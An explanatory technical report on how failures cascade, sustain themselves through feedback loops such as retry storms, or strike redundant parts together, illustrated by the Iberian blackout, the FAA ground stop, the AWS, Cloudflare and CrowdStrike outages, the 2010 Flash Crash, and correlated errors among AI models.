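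The loss of generation also made the grid's frequency fall, and automatic load shedding began to disconnect customers. Load shedding is the standard remedy for a power shortage, but reducing the load on the lines tends to raise the voltage. Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, the lines to France disconnected, and by 12:33:24 the Iberian grid had collapsed, 27 seconds after the loss at Granada. Restoring supply took until the early hours of the next day.

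The grid was short of capacity to absorb reactive power that morning, although its lines were well below their load limits. An operator watching only for overloaded lines would have missed the shortage, which shows up in voltage readings and in how much equipment is still available to lower the voltage.

### The US ground stop of November 2026

A failure can also spread as unwanted network traffic. On November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide because a flood of messages had disrupted its telecommunications network. Conventional routers, which direct data according to fixed rules, sent the flood and overwhelmed older equipment that carries radar data and conversations between controllers and pilots.

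Early reports focused on a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, later attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade of one circuit from copper to fibre. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians first tried and failed to install the device on October 21. He said that when they returned on November 13, the router still had trouble configuring itself because of a fault in the fibre line, but a technician forced the installation through. The flood then began on a backup copper line.

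The two accounts fit together, with the incompatibility as a latent fault that the forced installation triggered. They assign blame differently, though, and the matter is not settled. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes HPE, the device's maker, as saying that the device worked exactly as configured and was not a router. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed inadequate monitoring and a configuration error that created a data loop. His department has asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor.

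Bedford told Congress that three elements had to coincide exactly, which would explain why 68 similar devices had caused no trouble. But a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned. Either the combination is less rare than it sounds, or the flood from Arkansas set off the second router.

The flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to the agency's account in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). That is 200 to 250 a second, which would be a light load for most modern equipment. The older equipment could not handle it, and radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA says that switching to a backup radio seldom takes more than a minute (Scribner, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, 2026), but this time controllers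 reported trouble on both their primary and backup lines.

Distance gave the centres little protection because the messages spread throughout the network. Inside the network this was a cascade, in which malfunctioning routers overloaded other equipment. For the 17 centres it was closer to a common-cause failure, since they all depended on the same network and no centre brought down another. Investigators have not yet explained whether the overloaded equipment responded to the flood of messages by retrying repeatedly, a process covered in the next section. According to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026), officials saw no link to a Microsoft outage earlier that week.

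One of the two remedies that ended the danger was isolation, which means cutting a failing part off from the rest. Engineers found excess traffic at two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both. Blocking them caused little disruption because the network could do without two sites for a few hours.

Halting departures was a form of load shedding that kept new flights from adding to the work of controllers whose radios and radar had become unreliable. It did not reduce the flood of messages. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and all landed safely. Because no new flights replaced them, the controllers' workload fell with each landing.

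ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) puts the first instability at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time and the order to halt at 3:54, although the FAA puts the halt at about 3:30. Departures resumed at 8:15. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the halt. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) reports that Duffy later put the total at more than 18,000 cancelled flights and over 1.5 million affected passengers.

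The decision to halt flights looks sound given what the FAA knew. At 3:54 the agency did not know where the flood came from or whether it would spread, and a cancelled flight is a much smaller loss than a collision. A smaller halt might have done less harm, since five of the 22 centres were not disrupted, but many flights cross several centres. Controllers might also have managed without a halt, since some radios and radar feeds were still working.

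The FAA later switched off the broadcast function, which sends a message to many devices at once, on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones. L3Harris has also asked a router manufacturer to change its software. These measures matter because the upgrade is unfinished. Bedford said the agency had completed 3,700 conversions from copper to fibre and had 1,500 left. If one conversion in 3,700 causes a flood and nothing else changes, the remaining work carries about a one-in-three chance of another. One event is a weak basis for an estimate, but thousands of successful conversions do not rule out another flood.

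### What reserve capacity and isolation buy

To compare the remedies, suppose the ten generators carry a total load of 850, each independently has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and engineers repair every failure overnight.

| Arrangement | Failures it can survive | Chance of losing the whole supply on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten generators sharing the load | one | 0.43%, or about once in eight months |
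| Twelve generators sharing the load | three | 0.0005%, or about once in 600 years |
| Two separate groups of five | none in either group | 0.24%, or about once in 14 months |

Adding two generators increases capacity by a fifth and makes a total loss almost a thousand times less likely. The risk falls this much because four generators now have to fail on the same day, and only if they fail independently.

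Isolation does much worse here. Splitting the generators into two groups roughly halves the chance of losing all power, but a single failure now brings down its whole group, because the remaining four generators cannot carry the group's load of 425. The town would lose at least half its supply on nearly one day in ten. To survive one failure, a group of five must keep 20% of its capacity in reserve, while a group of ten needs only 10%.

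Isolation is more useful when the connection carries the harm and the isolated part contributes little. Both conditions held at El Dorado and Amarillo. Disconnecting the lines between Spain and France protected the rest of Europe from the collapse, but it also cut off Spain and Portugal from any further help. Before isolating part of a network, an operator has to ask whether that part can survive alone.

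Load shedding needs no spare equipment, but it has to happen quickly. With ten generators each loaded at 92, the first failure leaves a capacity of 900 to meet a demand of 920. Dropping 20 immediately keeps the other 900 supplied. If the operator waits until another generator has failed, they must drop 120, and each further failure adds 100. The air traffic controllers had minutes to act, but the Iberian grid operators had seconds, so only an automatic system could have responded in time.

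An automatic system also has to choose correctly what to shed. Disconnecting customers would have saved the overloaded generators, but on the Iberian grid it tended to raise a voltage that was already too high. When operators have time to choose, they can protect the most important demand, as the FAA did by letting medical, police and military flights continue during the halt.

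## How a failure sustains itself after its cause has gone

Blocking two sites was enough to settle the air traffic network in November 2026. In a metastable failure, by contrast, nothing improves when engineers remove the cause, because a feedback loop keeps the overload going. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), after they had spent years operating services that run on many computers at once.

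The framework has three states. A stable system recovers from a temporary overload once the trigger has gone. A vulnerable system works just as well from day to day, but a strong enough trigger can push it into the third state, metastable failure. A vulnerable system may never have failed before, so these failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

### A retry storm

Suppose a server can answer 300 requests a second and receives 280. It answers them in order of arrival, and the users' software resends a request once if it gets no answer within three seconds. Then the server freezes briefly.

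If the freeze lasts two seconds, 560 requests pile up. The server reaches each one before its three seconds are up, so the software sends no copies, and the spare capacity of 20 requests a second clears the backlog in 28 seconds.

If the freeze lasts four seconds, the requests from the first second pass their time limit, and the user's software adds 280 copies to the queue. When the server resumes, 1,400 requests are waiting, which is 4.7 seconds of work. Every new request now waits more than three seconds, so the software sends each one twice and the server receives 560 requests a second. The server is working at full speed again, but the queue grows by 260 requests a second, and nearly every answer arrives after the time limit.

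Repairing whatever caused the freeze no longer helps. Demand has to fall until even the doubled load fits, which means fewer than 150 new requests a second. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the general rule for the load below which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone:

safe load = C / (w_L × w_C)

Here C is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the example w_L is 2 and w_C is 1, so the safe load is 150. If the software could resend each request twice, the safe load would be 100, and if it could resend without limit, no load would be safe.

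Few operators stay below the safe load, because doing so wastes capacity, and here it would leave half the server idle. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) points out that adding retries lowers the everyday error rate, because a second attempt often succeeds where the first failed. A team that judges its changes by that rate may therefore keep adding retries, and so turn small outages into large ones.

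### Evidence from real outages

Bronson and colleagues based their account on simplified examples from Facebook and gave no figures for other companies. Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and collected 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one case from inside Twitter. The failures occurred in conventional cloud software, such as databases and message queues.

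Retries sustained more than half of the failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or latent bugs, and surges in demand contributed to about 35% of the incidents. Nearly half the incidents had more than one trigger. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted over three days. At least four of Amazon Web Services' fifteen major outages in the previous decade were metastable.

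Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, so the survey probably misses many short ones and overstates how long a typical failure lasts. Huang and colleagues also had to judge from incomplete descriptions whether a loop existed, and they marked some cases as only plausible. The survey is good evidence that the pattern recurs across companies, but it cannot show how often a vulnerable system fails.

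Huang and colleagues then reproduced the failure in a database that kept copies of its data on three servers. The users' software waited three seconds for each answer and could resend a request up to four times. The researchers cut the main server's processing power for a few seconds and checked whether the database recovered.

| Processing power removed | Length of cut | Requests a second | Result |
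|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that failed, attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second while successful ones fell to about 600. One extra second turned a brief slowdown into a lasting failure, so a test with a slightly milder trigger would have made the database look safe.

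In the Twitter case, a feedback loop reduced capacity. Software has to find and free memory it no longer needs, a process called garbage collection. During a test at peak load, a long queue of jobs filled the memory, garbage collection took more processing time, the jobs slowed down and the queue grew longer. Operators reduced the load three times. At one point demand was more than 20% lower than before the trouble began, but the queue was over 50% longer and the success rate was still falling. The service recovered only after the operators restarted it.

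### Predicting when a system will get stuck

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to find vulnerable settings before an outage. Its model tracks the number of requests in the system and the number waiting to be retried. For each combination of the two, it calculates which way the system will tend to drift. A stable system always drifts back to a short queue, and one too overloaded to recover always drifts to a full queue. A metastable system can settle in either condition, depending on where it starts.

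In the main example, a server can process an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Each request times out after nine seconds, and the software can resend it up to three times. A surge to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds fills the queue. In the simulation, the queue was still full ten minutes after the surge ended. Without retries, a backlog of 100 requests would shrink by about one every two seconds and clear in a little over three minutes.

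The timeout explains the difference. At 10 requests a second, a request with 90 others ahead of it waits about nine seconds, so a queue much longer than 90 guarantees retries. Processing times vary, so some requests time out in shorter queues too, and the predicted recovery time begins to rise steeply once the queue has room for about 75. A server that limited its queue to about 75 requests would refuse more users during a surge but recover much sooner.

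Alvaro and colleagues changed one setting at a time and found that this server was metastable with timeouts between 5 and 10 seconds, or with arrivals between 9 and 10.5 requests a second. They also used the model to choose a remedy. In simulation, limiting arrivals to 8 requests a second, only 16% below the normal load, emptied the queue quickly.

A stuck system in this model always recovers eventually, because a chance run of quick answers will empty the queue, but the wait can be very long. For a pair of linked servers based on an industrial service, the model's measure of settling time was ten million seconds, or nearly four months.

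Finding the drift takes milliseconds, while a realistic load test can take a day or more to set up. The predictions were inaccurate until the researchers adjusted the model's settings to match simulated runs. They also checked the predicted recovery times against simulations rather than real outages. The predictions are therefore more reliable for comparing two designs than for telling customers when a service will return.

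### Faults and failures

Huang and colleagues sorted metastable failures into four types by whether the trigger and the sustaining loop each added load or removed capacity. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that this describes symptoms. In a retry storm, the loop both adds load and removes capacity, because clients send copies of their requests and the server wastes capacity on copies of requests it has already answered.

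Farahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish a metastable fault from a metastable failure. The fault is a cycle of parts in which each part, while correcting its own problem, can create a problem for the next. This fault is latent because the parts can also help each other recover. A failure follows only if events are timed so that the harmful actions keep getting ahead of the helpful ones. The researchers prove that, under the assumptions of their model, a system without such a cycle cannot have a metastable failure. Designers can therefore search for such cycles by checking how each part affects its neighbours, without simulating the whole system.

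Their main new case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A conventional program there, the cluster manager, kept a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it regular signals, and when the signals stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and failed to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake. Meanwhile, the few servers still active became overloaded too, and when the replacements arrived, they also became overloaded and were put to sleep. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

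Overload still drove this loop, because only overloaded servers missed their signals, although Farahbakhsh and colleagues present it as a failure that the older overload theory would not capture because its visible symptom was an oscillation. The case better supports their other point, that timing can be what needs repair. Their redesigned manager wakes a replacement first and delays the sleep command for longer than the waking time plus the time limit for a missing signal. For a model of the platform, though not the platform itself, they prove that this manager recovers from any temporary round of crashes, provided that servers stop missing signals as soon as enough of them are active.

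The two approaches also treat the queue's history differently. Alvaro and colleagues' model uses only the current counts of requests, regardless of how new requests and copies are ordered in the queue. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that this history matters, because new requests time out while the server does useless work on old copies ahead of them.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, DynamoDB, a database service on which much of Amazon Web Services (AWS) depends, became unreachable in northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the failure began in DNS, the directory that translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of its computers. The systems that failed were conventional automation that followed fixed rules.

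One program, the Planner, regularly produced new lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied the latest list, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. Each Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but only once, before it started.

That night one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer lists and another Enactor applied one of them. The delayed Enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one, since it had made its check long before. Almost at the same moment, the faster Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted the old list as out of date. The deletion emptied DynamoDB's directory entry and left the system in a state that prevented any Enactor from repairing the entry. Perrow's warning that backups add parts that can interact applies closely here, because the race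 required more than one Enactor.

Engineers found the fault within an hour and restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., but customers still could not start new virtual servers. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers used DynamoDB to renew a lease on each machine every few minutes, and it could not start a virtual server on a machine without a valid lease. Many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished. The system put the failed attempts back in the queue, which kept the queue too long for the next attempts to succeed.

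This part of the outage was a metastable failure, sustained by retries. Amazon's summary calls it "congestive collapse" and says engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines in the lease manager, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, three hours after the original fault had ended.

The recovery then overloaded other systems. The program that connects new virtual servers to the network had a large backlog and fell hours behind. Automatic health checks tested new servers before they were connected, marked them as faulty and took them out of service, then put them back when a later check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system, which set off automatic failovers that removed working capacity. Engineers switched the failovers off at 9:36 a.m. The disruption ended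 at 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after it began, although the empty directory entry accounted for less than three of those hours.

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout the outage, which suggests that the damage came mostly from systems that had to change something during that time. Amazon describes the failure in detail and openly criticizes its own design, but it gives no queue lengths or processing rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how close the lease manager normally was to collapse.

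### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of their losses within minutes. Much of the trading was automated, and the official explanation centres on a program that followed a fixed rule. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to September 30.

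The regulators traced the crash to an investor selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another. This "hot potato" trading raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

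Higher volume made the algorithm sell faster, which could create a loop. Suppose each contract it sells leads to five trades within a minute. The algorithm then sells another 0.45 of a contract in the next minute, so the effect fades. In the branching model, r is 0.09 times the number of trades each contract leads to, so the loop grows by itself only if that number is more than about eleven.

High-frequency traders exchanged about 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., a third of the total, which the brokerage Themis Trading puts at 424,000. Themis Trading argues that this volume drove the algorithm to finish in twenty minutes. However, the algorithm's 9% target would have required selling about 38,000 contracts against that total, and the investor had sold only about 35,000 in the thirteen minutes to 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.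 The algorithm evidently fell behind its target, so the feedback loop through trading volume was probably weaker than the algorithm's rule implies.

CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, rejected the regulators' emphasis on one seller. In a response quoted in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and described the sale as ordinary protection against falling prices. The percentage is correct but not very informative, because volume counts the same contract again each time it changes hands. FOW's figures for lasting changes of ownership are more useful. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, while investors who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000. The gap of about 30,000 was smaller than the seller's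 35,000 contracts.

Markets were already falling on bad economic news and buyers were scarce, so the sale alone does not explain the fall. The fast traders' programs behaved much as they had on the three previous days and did not need to malfunction to do harm. Behaviour that is harmless in a calm market made the fall worse when few other buyers remained. In a list of lessons reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the regulators warn that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large sale.

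At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades, as the industry institute IFM (2011) explains. The fast traders could no longer trade contracts with one another, while slower buyers had time to place orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then rose. The timing suggests that the pause broke the loop, but the safeguard acts only when prices are moving violently, so some rebound might have followed anyway.

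A feedback loop sustained the crash, as in a metastable failure, but the crash ended before its trigger did. The AWS failure continued for hours after its trigger had gone, whereas prices in the E-Mini market recovered while the algorithm was still selling, which it did until 2:51. The market could therefore absorb the large sale once enough buyers had returned.

### Breaking the loop

One remedy for a retry storm is for software to wait longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. This practice, called exponential backoff, eliminates the failure in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, but it also makes users wait. If every user's software follows the same timetable, the retries arrive in waves, so engineers usually add a random delay. Software can also limit the number of retries, but attempts multiply across layers. If software at three successive layers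 makes up to three attempts each, a single click can produce 27 requests.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to let the server answer new requests before copies. In the frozen-server example, the 280 new requests a second fit within the server's capacity of 300. If the server handled those first, users would get their answers in time and the copies would stop arriving, without the server turning anyone away. However, the server must be able to recognise copies with little work, and this method cannot help if new requests alone exceed the server's capacity.

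Software cannot simply stop using timeouts, because a sender that gets no reply cannot tell whether the message was lost, the other computer has crashed or it is only slow, as Borrill (2026) explains in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. Borrill proposes a different network design to replace this guesswork, but reports no measurements of it. Lengthening the timeout is easier. When Huang and colleagues raised it from one second to two in a cache experiment, the system withstood larger triggers, but it would also have taken twice as long to notice a real failure.

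A circuit breaker in software stops all requests to a service that appears to be failing, waits, and then lets a few through as a test. Blocking both new requests and copies gives the service time to clear its queue. However, the breaker may trip when the service is not failing. AWS's health checks made a similar error and removed working capacity when customers needed it most. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, reports that such safeguards still prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in large cloud services. Amazon kept its automatic failover and is adding a limit on how much capacity it can remove at once.

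A trading pause works only in the market it covers. The five-second pause covered the E-Mini, but a second shortage of buyers began at about the same time in individual shares. CME afterwards asked for consistent limits across linked markets. A pause that traders expect may also encourage them to sell before it starts, and a pause that ends before buyers return only postpones the fall.

Load shedding and restarting are the usual last resorts. Engineers had to shed load in over half of the incidents in Huang and colleagues' survey, and the common mistake is to shed too little. In the retry example, even cutting demand from 280 to 200 requests a second leaves a load of 400, still well over capacity. At Twitter, operators shed load three times and still had to restart the service.

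Restarting clears the queue, but it can also empty the cache. The database that could support 3,000 requests a second with a full cache can support only 300 with an empty one, so admitting everyone at once would overwhelm it again. Operators have to admit about a tenth of the usual demand at first and raise the limit as the cache fills. AWS also limited requests, starting at 4:14 a.m. It began relaxing the limits at 11:23 and took almost two and a half hours more to return to normal, during which some customers' requests failed so that the rest could succeed.

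## Why parts meant to be independent fail together

A common-cause failure can occur whenever parts share a design, supplier or file of instructions, even without a cascade or a sustaining loop. Spare parts protect against it much less than multiplying the individual failure probabilities would suggest.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a chemical plant has three shutdown channels, any one of which can stop the process, and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that all three share, such as a technician setting every sensor to the same wrong value. The shared cause disables all three channels with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand.

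Engineers call this the beta-factor model, after the Greek letter that stands for the shared fraction of failures. For n channels that each fail with probability p, the chance of losing them all is:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Adding channels shrinks only the second term. In the last column of the table, each channel also has an assumed 1-in-10,000 chance of a fault that disables the whole system, such as a short circuit.

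| Channels | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared | Also, each channel can disable the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% | 0.128% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% | 0.130% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.100% | 0.140% |

When channels share a tenth of their failures, adding a third provides almost no extra protection. If each channel can also cause harm, three are slightly worse than two.

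The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards at a nuclear site can add risk, because any of them might be a thief's accomplice. If the chance is one in 1,000 for each guard, the chance that the force includes an accomplice rises from about 1% with ten guards to about 5% with fifty. Sagan also argues that people put in less effort when they expect someone else to catch a problem, and that organisations take more risks when they believe their backups will protect them.

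The beta-factor model's result depends almost entirely on β, which is hard to measure because total failures are rare. If β is 1% instead of 10%, all three channels are ten times less likely to fail together. The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel, while a real one may disable only two of the three.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

For identical copies of a program, β can be close to 1, because an input that crashes one copy will crash them all. Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that many websites place between themselves and their visitors. The network-monitoring service ThousandEyes (2025) reported that much of this network began returning error pages on November 18, 2025, disrupting X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services.

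Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. According to Cloudflare (2025), the fault that caused the outage was in the conventional software around the model, not in the model itself. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request it considers, and a database query produces a new file every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate entries. The file grew past a fixed limit of 200 features. The proxies, the programs that pass traffic between visitors and websites, could not handle an oversized file, so they crashed.

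A limit of 200 features seemed generous because the model used only about 60. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare does not explain in its published account how the total passed 200.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy at the time, so two versions were in service. The new version crashed. The old one kept passing traffic but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned people away. Customers on the old version who did not use the scores noticed nothing. The difference between the versions limited the damage, though nobody had planned it for that purpose.

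Two misleading signs delayed the diagnosis. Engineers were updating the database machines gradually, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, so some of the team suspected an attack on both the network and the page. Engineers distributed an earlier version of the file by 14:30, and all services were back to normal at 17:06.

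### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8 million Windows devices and disrupted airports, workplaces and health services (Raghavajosyula, 2025, *Measuring the Effects of the CrowdStrike Outage on Internet Traffic*). CrowdStrike's software includes machine-learning models, but this update contained fixed rules for recognising suspicious behaviour.

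CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch present since February. The definition of a new type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every earlier rule of that type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. One of the rules sent out on July 19 required a particular value for that input, so the program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

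Several layers of testing missed the mismatch. The test cases accepted any value for the 21st input. A separate program checked each new rule before release, but it expected 21 inputs because it relied on the same faulty definition. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes lined up because the check and the rule shared the same wrong number, rather than by chance.

Linux and macOS machines did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. An organisation that ran a mix of operating systems therefore still had some working computers. Overall internet traffic also looked fairly normal. Raghavajosyula and colleagues examined five European networks and found a clear drop in traffic, about 8.5%, in only one. On that network, an affected media company received up to 14 times its usual traffic.

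### Staged rollout and the last good configuration

Both companies sent a faulty file to nearly all their machines before seeing how it affected a few. In a staged rollout, engineers send a change to a small group of machines and watch for trouble before sending it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the 8 million devices, the update would have crashed 80,000. CrowdStrike now releases such rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to receive them.

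This remedy works best for faults that appear immediately. It would have stopped the July update, but not the February release that introduced the mismatch, because no rule yet depended on the 21st input. It also has to cover everything a change produces. Cloudflare's engineers were updating their database gradually, but the file it generated went to the entire network at once, so the gradual update only made the failure intermittent and harder to understand.

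The main argument against staging is that it delays updates. Both files carried defences against new attacks, and Cloudflare refreshes its bot features every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. An hour-long rollout leaves some customers with outdated protection until it finishes, but for most customers that is a much smaller loss than an outage.

Falling back to the last good configuration involves no such delay. When a machine receives a file it cannot use, it keeps the old one. This works only if the machine detects the problem before it crashes, and it can detect only certain problems. A check on the number of features would have rejected Cloudflare's oversized file, but it would accept a file containing 60 features with the wrong values.

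Cloudflare had another global outage on December 5, 2025, and then spent several months changing how it makes such updates. Cloudflare (2026) reports that most configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic reversal if errors increase. Its systems keep the last good configuration where possible. If none is available, each product either lets traffic through with reduced protection or blocks it, as decided in advance.

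The company has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and it updates the free customers' copy first. Its engineers rely on Cloudflare's own products to reach their systems, so a network-wide outage could lock them out. They therefore built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026.

Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both outages. That is plausible for the November outage, because either the first stage or the fallback would have limited the damage from the oversized file. However, many products share the new release system, so it has to be more reliable than the separate methods it replaced.

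### Shared AI models

Cloudflare also uses AI to check all its code against a set of written rules. An AI reviewer that misses a certain kind of mistake may miss it in every program it reviews. Similarly, when many hospitals, banks or employers rely on one model, the same error may occur at all of them. Researchers call this reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

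Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their theory as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but produce a worse overall result than less accurate, independent judgments.

In a simplified example, three doctors vote on each diagnosis, and each is independently right 85% of the time, so the majority is right 94% of the time. If one doctor adopts the answers of a program that is right 90% of the time, the majority's accuracy rises to 95%. If a second doctor does the same, that doctor becomes more accurate, but the two now always agree and outvote the third, so the majority's accuracy falls to 90%.

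Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics have overstated the danger of sharing one algorithm. In their main example, hiring, the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. They accept that a group of different algorithms uses more information, but add that a single system combining them all could do at least as well, if that proves practical. Their point about jobs does not apply to safety, because the number of accidents is not fixed. When one model checks another, the check misses every error they share.

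Different models can make the same mistakes, so using several does not guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

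The researchers also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so part of the difference may come from the models correctly rejecting the same people.

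Later work questions how much of the agreement comes from the models themselves. Suppose two models each get 10% of easy questions wrong and 50% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model is wrong 30% of the time, so multiplying their error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 9% of questions. But if their errors are independent within each difficulty level, both will be wrong on 13%, because the same questions are hard for both. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) allowed for difficulty and found that much of the excess agreement shrank or reversed.

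They also found that if all the models being compared share a blind spot, the questions in it simply look difficult, and the correction hides the similarity it should reveal. The test itself can also be flawed, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found cases in which models agreed on a "wrong" answer for that reason.

When someone relies on two models to check each other, nobody catches the errors in the 13%, whatever their cause. The remedy does depend on the cause. A different model may help with a shared blind spot, but a question that is hard for every model needs a person, a calculation or some other kind of check.

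### What a mixture of models adds

Software engineers tried a similar remedy long before language models, by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programmers and found that the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

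Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle is sometimes enough. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting easily removes errors that only one program makes. Voting did little to correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

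*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from a mixture of models raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, as redundancy calculations usually assume. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%.

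A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps explain why changing models may achieve so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

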